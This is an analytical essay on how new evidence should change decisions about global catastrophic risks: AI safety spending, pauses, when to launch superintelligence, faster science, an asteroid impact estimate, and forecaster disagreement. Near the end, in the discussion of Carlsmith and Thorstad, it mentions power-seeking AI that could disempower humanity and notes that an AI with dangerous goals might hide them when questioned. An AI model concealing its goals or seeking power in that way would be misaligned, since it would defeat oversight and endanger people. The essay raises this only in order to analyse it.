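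Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, works through a decision of this type for several global catastrophic risks (GCRs). Published figures for V, the value of preventing a global catastrophe, run from $10 billion to infinity, so he does not use one. He treats every event above a certain threshold as equally bad and ranks precautions by how much they lower the yearly chance of such an event per dollar, so the ranking does not depend on V.

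His example has two precautions. One is a system to track and deflect asteroids and comets, which he prices at $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. The other is a stockpile that would feed 7 billion people for a year at 70 cents per person per day, or about $1.8 trillion. The table gives the averages of the risks he assumes and the range of effects he allows for each precaution.

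| Risk | Average chance per year | Share removed by tracking and deflection | Share removed by the food stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible asteroids and comets | 1 in 1.7 million | 10–90% | 10–90% |
| Dark comets, which are hard to see coming | 1 in 130,000 | none | 10–90% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 2,700 | none | 10–90% |

These averages are very uncertain. The risk from dark comets could range from almost zero to about twice the average, even before Barrett adds a further margin of error, and the yearly risk from nuclear war could range from zero to 1 in 1,000. His computer model drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated each time which precaution was more cost-effective.

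If the comparison includes nuclear war, the stockpile is on average about two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking and deflection, and it has an 80% chance of being the better buy. If it includes only asteroids and comets, tracking and deflection is about twenty times as cost-effective as the stockpile and has a 99.9% chance of being the better buy. So an agency responsible only for asteroids would choose differently from one responsible for every global catastrophe, even if they agreed on all the probabilities.

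On these averages, the stockpile would no longer rank first if a finding lowered the estimated yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 7,600, a factor of a little under three. As with AI and pandemics, an ordinary revision could change which precaution comes first, however large the stakes are.

To value perfect information, Barrett takes the precaution that turns out to be best in each run. He calculates what the same reduction in risk would have cost at the rate offered by the precaution chosen without research, then subtracts the best precaution's actual cost. The average over all runs is $2 billion if nuclear war counts and $400 million if it doesn't. Counting nuclear war makes the research more valuable because it leaves much more doubt about which precaution is better.

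These figures are small next to the price of the stockpile, partly because Barrett ranks precautions by risk reduction per dollar, which ignores how much risk each one removes in total. A government that switched from the stockpile to tracking and deflection would spend 1/240 as much, but it would be left with the entire risk of nuclear war. Barrett's formula can also give research a positive value when the same precaution is best before and after it, whereas in Good's framework such research is worth nothing for that decision. Barrett calls the model notional, and it assumes that the risks are independent and that budgets are no obstacle. Its dollar figures are best treated as an illustration, but the ranking depends on nuclear war because the gap between the assumed risks is so large.

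Barrett suggests that in practice people could buy the most cost-effective precaution first, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is low enough. If they could afford both precautions in his example, a finding that reversed the ranking would change only the order in which they bought them.

### How much to spend

A government that has settled on a precaution still has to decide how much of it to buy. Suppose that spending x leaves a risk of

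pe⁻ᵏˣ

where k measures how well the money works. Each extra dollar then removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. The government wants to minimise its spending plus the expected loss, x + pVe⁻ᵏˣ, so it should stop when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

kpVe⁻ᵏˣ = 1, which gives x = ln(kpV)/k

If kpV is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

Halving the risk estimate p lowers the best level of spending x by ln 2/k, whatever the value of V. Spending ln 2/k halves the risk, so if a study halves the estimate instead, the government can spend that much less and leave the same remaining risk. If 1/k is $50 billion, the saving is about $35 billion. The table shows the best level of spending at three levels of risk.

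| Estimated risk | Present-people view (V = $8 × 10¹⁵) | Total view (V = $10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $369 billion | $1,071 billion |
| 0.5% | $334 billion | $1,036 billion |
| 0.01% | $139 billion | $841 billion |

Halving the estimate saves $35 billion on either view. That is 9% of the budget on the present-people view and 3% on the total view, so the cut looks less important when the stakes are larger. A study can therefore matter to only one of two decisions, whether the government should act or how much it should spend, even when the policymaker, the risk and the stakes are the same.

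The value of perfect information doesn't depend on V here either. If m is the average of the values that p might have, it comes to

(ln m − E[ln p])/k

as long as some spending is worthwhile at every one of those values. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, so that m is 1.25%. Learning which figure is correct is worth about $11 billion on both moral views. When a government can adjust its budget freely, larger stakes neither add to the value of research on p nor take away from it.

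The formula overstates how much spending can reduce the risk. On the total view, it implies that we should spend until the risk falls to 1 in 200 billion, which hardly anyone thinks is possible. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a similar curve but assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar hurts people more as they give up more of their income.

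In his baseline, Jones assumes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over about the next ten years, that half of this risk is removable, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable part. He values an American life at $10 million and leaves out future generations. The table gives the share of GDP he finds it best to spend each year, first in the baseline and then with one assumption changed at a time.

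| Assumption | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

In this model, halving the risk nearly halves the budget. The result differs from the simpler formula's mainly because Jones assumes safety spending is much less effective. Halving the removable risk takes a year's GDP, roughly $28 trillion in the United States, instead of the $35 billion in the simpler example. By his approximation, the first dollar of spending brings about $3 of benefit, compared with $1,600 in the simpler example on the present-people view and $2 billion on the total view. A finding about the risk can change the budget more when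 a precaution is closer to breaking even.

Jones notes that if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend on reducing it would be zero. The same approximation puts the break-even risk at about a third of 1%. That is close to the median superforecaster's 0.38%, although that forecast covers the years to 2100 and his covers about a decade. So on his assumptions, someone who counts only present people has good reason to want to know whether the risk is 1% or a few times lower.

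Counting future people makes new research less likely to show that no spending is needed, as the argument from large stakes predicts. Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the other main assumptions varied too. When only present people counted, the best amount to spend was zero in 33% of the simulations. Counting just one future generation of equal size as well reduced that share to 15% and raised the average best amount from 8.1% of GDP to 18.4%.

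Jones's results also show that the best safety budget is lower than the baseline both when spending is less effective and when it is more effective. Ineffective spending is a poor buy, while very effective spending soon removes most of the risk that it can. The simpler formula behaves the same way once spending is well past the break-even point. If research showed that each dollar worked twice as well as expected, the best budget at a 1% risk would fall from $369 billion to $202 billion on the present-people view, and from $1,071 billion to $553 billion on the total view. Either cut is several times the $35 billion that the government would save if the risk turned out to be half as high.

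## Policies that might raise the risk as well as lower it

The fourth premise of the argument from large stakes is that the precaution lowers the risk and does not raise it. Many proposed AI policies could do both. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by a in one way and raises it by b in another. If it costs C, it is worth adopting when

aV − bV > C, or a − b > C/V

When V is very large, C/V is close to zero, so the decision depends on whether a, the amount by which the policy lowers the risk, is greater than b, the amount by which it raises it. High stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit, so they are no evidence of which is larger. A policy that raises the risk overall is bad at every value of V, even if it costs nothing.

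A mistake does more harm when the stakes are larger, so evidence about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk is also worth more, as it was in the choice between two safety programmes.

### Delaying advanced AI

The most disputed example is a delay in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which are recurring dangers such as nuclear war, and step risks, which are one-off dangers such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delay gives researchers more time to reduce the step risk, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to every state risk that a safe superintelligence could have ended.

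Let P be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if someone launches it now, a the amount by which a year of safety work lowers P, and h the chance that something else destroys humanity during that year. Waiting a year improves the chance of survival if

(1 − h)(1 − P + a) > 1 − P

which is roughly a > h(1 − P). V has cancelled out.

McAleese guessed in 2022 that P was 50% and that each year of safety work would lower it by about one percentage point. Natural risks add only 0.0001 points a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Human-made risks matter more, since Ord's total of 1 in 6 for the century, less his 1 in 10 for AI, leaves about 1 in 15, or roughly 0.07 points a year. Half of that is about 0.03 points, so on these figures a delay would still lower the total risk even if McAleese's guess about safety work were twenty times too high.

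This assumes that the delay changes nothing else about how people develop AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push work into the military, where there is less oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early may also seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

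How likely these problems are depends on who pauses. A leading developer that slows down alone can use its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive but thinks any lead is now only a few months. An international ban could last longer and would leave fewer places where the work could move. But it would need strict enforcement, which might become oppressive, and it could become permanent. If humanity needs advanced AI to fulfil its potential, a permanent ban might count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2002 definition.

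With some illustrative figures, a finding about enforcement is enough to reverse the policy. Suppose that a pause lowers the risk by 2 points if everyone complies, but raises it by 5 points if a less careful developer takes the lead. If there is a 30% chance of the bad result, the pause changes the risk by

(0.7 × −2) + (0.3 × 5) = +0.1 points

so it does slightly more harm than good. If a study of how well inspectors can monitor data centres lowered that chance to 20%, the pause would reduce the risk by 0.6 points. The study says nothing about how dangerous AI is, and its effect on the decision is the same on the present-people view and the total view.

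### When the level of risk decides the direction

A finding about how dangerous AI is can also show whether a policy helps or harms. This is one reason Carl Shulman, of Shulman and Thornley, would rather have a credible estimate of AI risk than billions of dollars to reduce it. He was replying to a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by the blogger harsimony, who argued that it hardly matters where between 1% and 99% the risk lies. Shulman's example was whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government considering a race has to compare the danger of an accident with the danger that someone else builds AGI first and misuses it. Shulman added that such estimates affect how much risk companies will accept and how long they will delay a system to test it.

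In reply, harsimony said that knowing the risk was above 1% was enough to tell which policies help and which do harm. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a forum post about the disagreement, criticizes Shulman's comment for not giving thresholds such as "race if the risk is below 2%, and don't if it is above 10%".

Such a threshold is easy to derive once the effects are quantified. Suppose that racing lowers the chance that a hostile government builds AGI first and sets up a permanent dictatorship by 1 percentage point, but raises the chance of a fatal accident by half. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing lowers the total risk only if the accident risk without racing is below 2%, because half of that risk must be less than 1 point. The government should therefore race if the accident risk is 1.5% but not if it is 10%, although both figures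 are above harsimony's 1%.

The forum post also describes a model by a writer called Froolow, who advises funders to prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world instead of planning for a risk in the middle. He recommends spending much more on finding out which world we live in. This is good advice when a policy that helps in one world does harm in the other.

### The lives that a delay would cost

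So far, the comparison has been between existential risks. Delay also does ordinary harm, because people who die in the meantime might have lived if advanced AI had improved medicine sooner. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose a year's delay leads to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. This is an upper bound, because new treatments would take time to reach everyone and AI would save nobody if it caused the catastrophe.

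V no longer cancels completely, because those 60 million lives are not multiplied by it. The delay is worthwhile if its net reduction in extinction risk is more than:

- present-people view: 60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points
- total view, with 10¹⁶ future lives: 60 million / 10¹⁶ = 6 in a billion

McAleese's guess of one point a year passes both tests, but only narrowly on the present-people view, where the delay saves 80 million lives and loses 60 million. If a study halved his figure, the delay would fail the test on that view but still pass on the total view. Someone who holds the total view can therefore ignore almost any finding about the size of the benefit, as long as they know the net effect is a benefit.

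Bostrom's paper works out the best timing on the present-people view. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his first model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

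(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice in that model is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety work lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. His formula for the best delay amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

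where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The number of people alive does not appear, because everyone faces the same trade-off. The table applies the formula to three rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
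|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress in reducing the risk can favour an early launch because waiting gains little. New estimates of the risk can also change the best launch date a great deal. If the risk falls by 10% a year, halving the estimate of today's risk brings that date forward by 6.6 years, as long as some delay is still worthwhile.

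On the total view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity, which was about 0.07% a year on Ord's figures, compared with an ordinary death rate of 2.5%. The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the yearly chance of another catastrophe and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, the launch level is about 0.7%, instead of 19% using the ordinary death rate, and a world that starts at 20% should wait about 32 years instead of 8 months. If progress is only 1% a year, the launch level is 6.5%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighs the risk from AI against other dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. The best delay depends heavily on the moral view, though a wait of 32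 years also gives the problems on Bostrom's list much longer to develop.

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. In his later models, the best policy is therefore often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. In some of them, it is worth speeding up development to reach the pause sooner. Whether an extra year helps or harms can therefore depend on when it comes, which a government may miss if it asks only whether to delay AI.

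He also models tests of the finished system. At the start, the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a risk of 20% fails 20% of the time. If we leave aside any safety progress before the first test, a pass lowers the average estimate to about 20% and a failure raises it to about 80%. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

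### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Most of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns the decision to count only people alive now. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Others objected that almost everyone would care about human extinction even if everyone now alive were happy.

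Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the present-people view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks its implications are worth knowing. He pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia. According to the preface to the forum version, he originally planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk as well, but left that for future work. The difference between 8 months and 32 years suggests that that analysis could reverse much of the advice.

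Another objection is that the 97% limit treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, so life expectancy is the same too. On the total view the cases are very different, because in the second case the surviving 3% could rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. More fundamentally, the figure is a poor guide to policy because governments can launch later.

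### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending appeared earlier, has also asked how much risk is worth taking for faster growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but has a chance δ of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. It is worth using the AI for longer as long as

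6δ < 10%

so δ has to be below about 1.7%. The size of the population and the value of the future multiply both the gain and the loss, so they cancel. The 6 rises as people get richer, because extra consumption then matters less to them than staying alive, and eventually they should stop.

Jones compares a yearly extinction risk of 1% with one of 2%, and calls both figures made up. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, then at 1% society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. At 2%, it should stop at once. A revision of the same size in the study at the start of the report barely affected the $10 billion programme, but here it determines the whole policy.

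The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. The case just described assumes γ = 1. If γ is 2 or more, the wellbeing that consumption can provide has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. With a yearly risk of 1% and γ = 2, society should use the AI for just 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, but AI can also halve the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

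| What AI achieves if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Longer lives make so much difference because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so delaying ordinary death can directly offset a risk of extinction. Expert estimates of a few percent for AI risk are near the highest acceptable level if AI brings only wealth, and far below it if AI also brings much longer lives. A medical finding could therefore change whether the risk is acceptable without changing the estimated risk.

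Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 3, a lower discount rate cuts the limit from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI does not improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 27% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. But this second result assumes that society must adopt AI now or never. If society can wait ten years for a safer system, later generations still get the longer lives, and a longtermist has little reason to accept a 91% risk.

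Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing for safety work. He reported in August 2025 that, because of an error, his code had selected the best option among nearby ones instead of the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Faster science

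Matt Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks a similar question about science as a whole. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help terrorists engineer deadly viruses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then asks how large the new dangers would have to be to make faster science a mistake.

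If the dangers cannot end civilisation, faster science is worthwhile as long as they kill less than about 0.15% of people each year, or about 12 million in a world of 8 billion. Clancy compares this threshold with forecasts from the tournament that also produced the estimates of AI risk. The experts on these dangers expect 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters do, but he finds that both groups' forecasts are far below the threshold.

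The choice between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts matters once extinction is included. The two groups are fairly close on the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100, with medians of 4% for the superforecasters and about 10% for the experts. But the experts' figure for the yearly risk of extinction is 140 times higher. With that figure, one version of Clancy's model counts against faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's current welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold would be vastly higher, at about 14,000 years if it rises in proportion to the difference in risk.

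Bostrom's Earth-only future of 10¹⁶ lives is worth about 125 million years of current welfare, if each of those lives is as good as a life today. Someone who expects that future should oppose faster science whichever group of forecasters is right. Someone who cares about only the next few decades can probably support it on either set of forecasts, though they would also have to ignore the benefits to later generations. For people who value the future at between 100 and 14,000 years of current welfare, the answer depends on which forecasters they trust. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

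This calculation assumes that faster science only raises the risk of extinction, but it might also end the danger sooner by producing better defences. Suppose engineered viruses pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year for 50 years, until new defences remove it. If faster science cuts the dangerous period to 45 years, it lowers the total risk as long as it raises the yearly risk by less than about 11%. The size of the future cancels out again, because the harm and the benefit are both changes in the risk of extinction.

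If faster science makes the danger start and end earlier by the same amount, the total risk stays the same. The risk rises if the defences come from elsewhere, on a date that science funding does not affect. Clancy gives the example of AI companies, which work mostly outside the universities and institutes that such funding supports. If AI would end the threat from engineered viruses in 2050 anyway, faster biology lengthens the period of danger by making it start earlier.

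## When evidence should change an estimate of catastrophic risk

The fifth premise of the argument from large stakes is that no single finding is likely to push the estimated risk below the break-even probability. Even if that is true, people still have to revise the estimate when the evidence changes. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, and then learns something that makes 1% more reasonable, should change their estimate to 1%, even though the $10 billion safety programme is worth its cost at either figure. The lower figure might matter to some other decision, such as whether to pause AI development.

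### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how large a revision should be. It is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

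Suppose a finding is three times as likely if a danger does not exist as if it does. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability of danger) would fall to 1 to 27 (about 3.6%). A second, independent finding of the same strength would lower the probability to about 1.2%.

The odds have to halve just over 30 times for an estimate to fall from 10% to the total view's threshold of 1 in 10 billion. The table shows how many independent findings would bring the estimate below each of three earlier thresholds, depending on how much more likely each finding is if the danger is not real than if it is.

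| Measure | Break-even probability | Twice as likely | Three times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion plan, present-people view | 1.25% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $10 billion programme, present-people view | 0.0125% | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| $10 billion programme, total view | 1 in 10 billion | 31 | 19 | 5 |

The fifth premise is therefore very plausible for the cheap programme on the total view, but two fairly modest findings would be enough to reject the expensive plan on the present-people view. Someone who starts at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate, would need only four middle-strength findings, instead of seven, to reject the $10 billion programme on the present-people view.

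### Studies that share a flaw

These counts assume that the findings are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the danger was real, the result of one study would not help us predict the result of the next. Studies of AI often violate this assumption. Ten teams may examine the same few models with the same benchmark, and if the benchmark misses a dangerous behaviour, all ten will miss it.

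Suppose every study would be reassuring if a danger were unreal, but there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that would make every study reassuring even if the danger were real. If one reassuring study is three times as likely when the danger is unreal, two are only about six times as likely, compared with nine times if the studies were independent. This ratio can never exceed ten, however many more studies arrive, so someone who starts out thinking the danger is 10% likely to be real can never get below 1.1%. Ten independent studies would have lowered that estimate to about 1 in 530,000. After the first few studies, one that uses a different method is therefore more useful than any number of repeats.

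### Expected changes

Someone who expects the next few years of research to lower their estimate of catastrophic risk on average should lower it now, because they already have the evidence for that expectation.

A person can think new research is more likely to lower their estimate of a risk than to raise it. Suppose a study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the danger is not real and a 30% chance if it is. For someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the study has an 84% chance of lowering that estimate to 3.6% and a 16% chance of raising it to about 44%. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is still exactly 10%.

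The asteroid 2024 YR4 provided a good example in early 2025. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon worked out that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area but not to threaten humanity. The table combines figures from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), The Washington Times (2025) and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025).

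| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimate of the chance of impact |
|---|---|
| January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| Between 7 and 18 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The European Space Agency's figures differed slightly, peaking at 2.8% and ending at 0.001%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that this rise and fall is familiar. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere in a very wide region. As they track it, the region shrinks, and the Earth takes up a larger share of the region as long as it is still inside. The estimate therefore rises until the Earth falls outside the region, then drops to almost zero.

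A NASA scientist told The Washington Times that he had known the risk was "likely to go away". That expectation was consistent with accepting the 3.1% estimate. Further tracking had about a 97% chance of showing a miss and a 3% chance of showing a hit, so the expected future estimate was still about 3%.

In six days, the new observations cut the odds of impact by a factor of about 800. Evidence that strong would lower a 10% estimate of AI risk to about 1 in 7,200, just short of the $10 billion programme's threshold on the present-people view. The changing estimate of impact also mattered for policy. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observatories around the world, issues a notification when the chance of impact reaches 1%, according to its final notice on the asteroid (IAWN, 2025). The estimate reached 1% in January and fell back below it within about a month.

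Astronomers also knew which further observations would help. The asteroid was about to become too faint to see until 2028. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), waiting until then would have left too little time to prepare a mission to deflect it, so astronomers searched old images from before its discovery. After they had ruled out an impact with the Earth, the asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) puts its closest distance from the Moon at 22,900 ± 800 kilometres. The new orbit also rules out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years.

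### When the calculation may be wrong

An estimate like NASA's 0.004% depends on astronomers having calculated the orbit correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this kind of assumption matters a great deal when a calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are high. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, the full probability is

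P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. To lower the total substantially, they would have to make a flaw less likely or show that a flaw would probably be harmless.

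Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is optimistic for most papers. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and some flawed papers don't need to be retracted. The error can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

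Some people feared that particle colliders would create black holes or a form of "strange" matter that could consume the Earth. A 1999 analysis estimated that the risk from strange matter at the RHIC, an American collider, was below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. But the argument took about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

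Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that the danger is real. The argument that one particle collider was safe, for example, relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who can make this observation must live on a planet that has survived, even if most planets do not. When they corrected the mistake, the estimated risk was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year.

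Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would have to be to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the second term of the formula to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no good reason to be that confident and called for more analysis before the collider started.

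The argument depends on the probability of disaster if the collider's safety report is flawed, and its proponents admit that nobody knows how to estimate this. It is roughly the probability someone would have given to a disaster before reading the report. A physicist who already found the idea far-fetched might reasonably put it well below 0.15%. The formula shows that people have to defend their estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate should be high.

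They also answer the objection that the problem seems hopeless because every argument might be flawed. Independent arguments can support one another. The main safety paper on black holes argued that they would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if such black holes were dangerous, similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

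The formula supports the fifth premise much more strongly on the total view than on the present-people view. Suppose researchers produce an argument that a type of AI is safe, with a 1% chance of a flaw and a 1% chance of extinction if there is one. The remaining risk is about 1 in 10,000, just below the present-people threshold for the $10 billion programme. To get the risk below 1 in 10 billion with the same 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100 million, which hardly anyone could justify. But the same reasoning would also keep many far-fetched dangers above the total view's threshold, so it doesn't show that AI deserves more attention than they do.

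### Arguments as evidence

Much of the case for AI risk is also an argument that might be flawed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has argued in several steps that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 30% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't, and gives it a 30% chance of being sound. Their overall estimate is

(0.3 × 30%) + (0.7 × 1%) = 9.7%

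Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that although power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, it doesn't follow that the system would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He points out that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other things. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on the stronger claim that many AI systems would seek power almost regardless of the harm to people. Thorstad examines an informal and a mathematical defence of that claim and concludes that neither establishes it.

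If Thorstad's paper lowers the reader's confidence in the argument from 30% to 10%, their estimate falls to 3.9%. If it persuades them that the argument is worthless, their estimate falls to 1%. The paper can't lower the estimate further, because the remaining 1% comes from dangers that the argument doesn't cover. Showing that the usual defences of a claim fail also doesn't show that the claim is false.

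Some of Thorstad's evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He told GPT-4o, an older chat model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. But a system with dangerous goals might give the same answer, and Thorstad notes that such a system could have reasons to hide those goals. The answer does count against the older worry that an AI system would take an instruction literally because it didn't understand what people meant.

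### What forecasters disagree about

No observation can resolve the risk from AI as telescopes did for the asteroid, so researchers have asked whether discussion can bring forecasters closer to agreement. The largest attempt was the 2022 tournament that produced the medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks went through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that helped others forecast better. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the medians reflect their views at that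 time.

The median forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters are closer than they look. Their odds differ by a factor of about eight, so two findings that were each three times as likely if the danger was not real would move a typical AI expert to slightly below the superforecasters' median. Yet few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully updating on each other's evidence. It makes more sense if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

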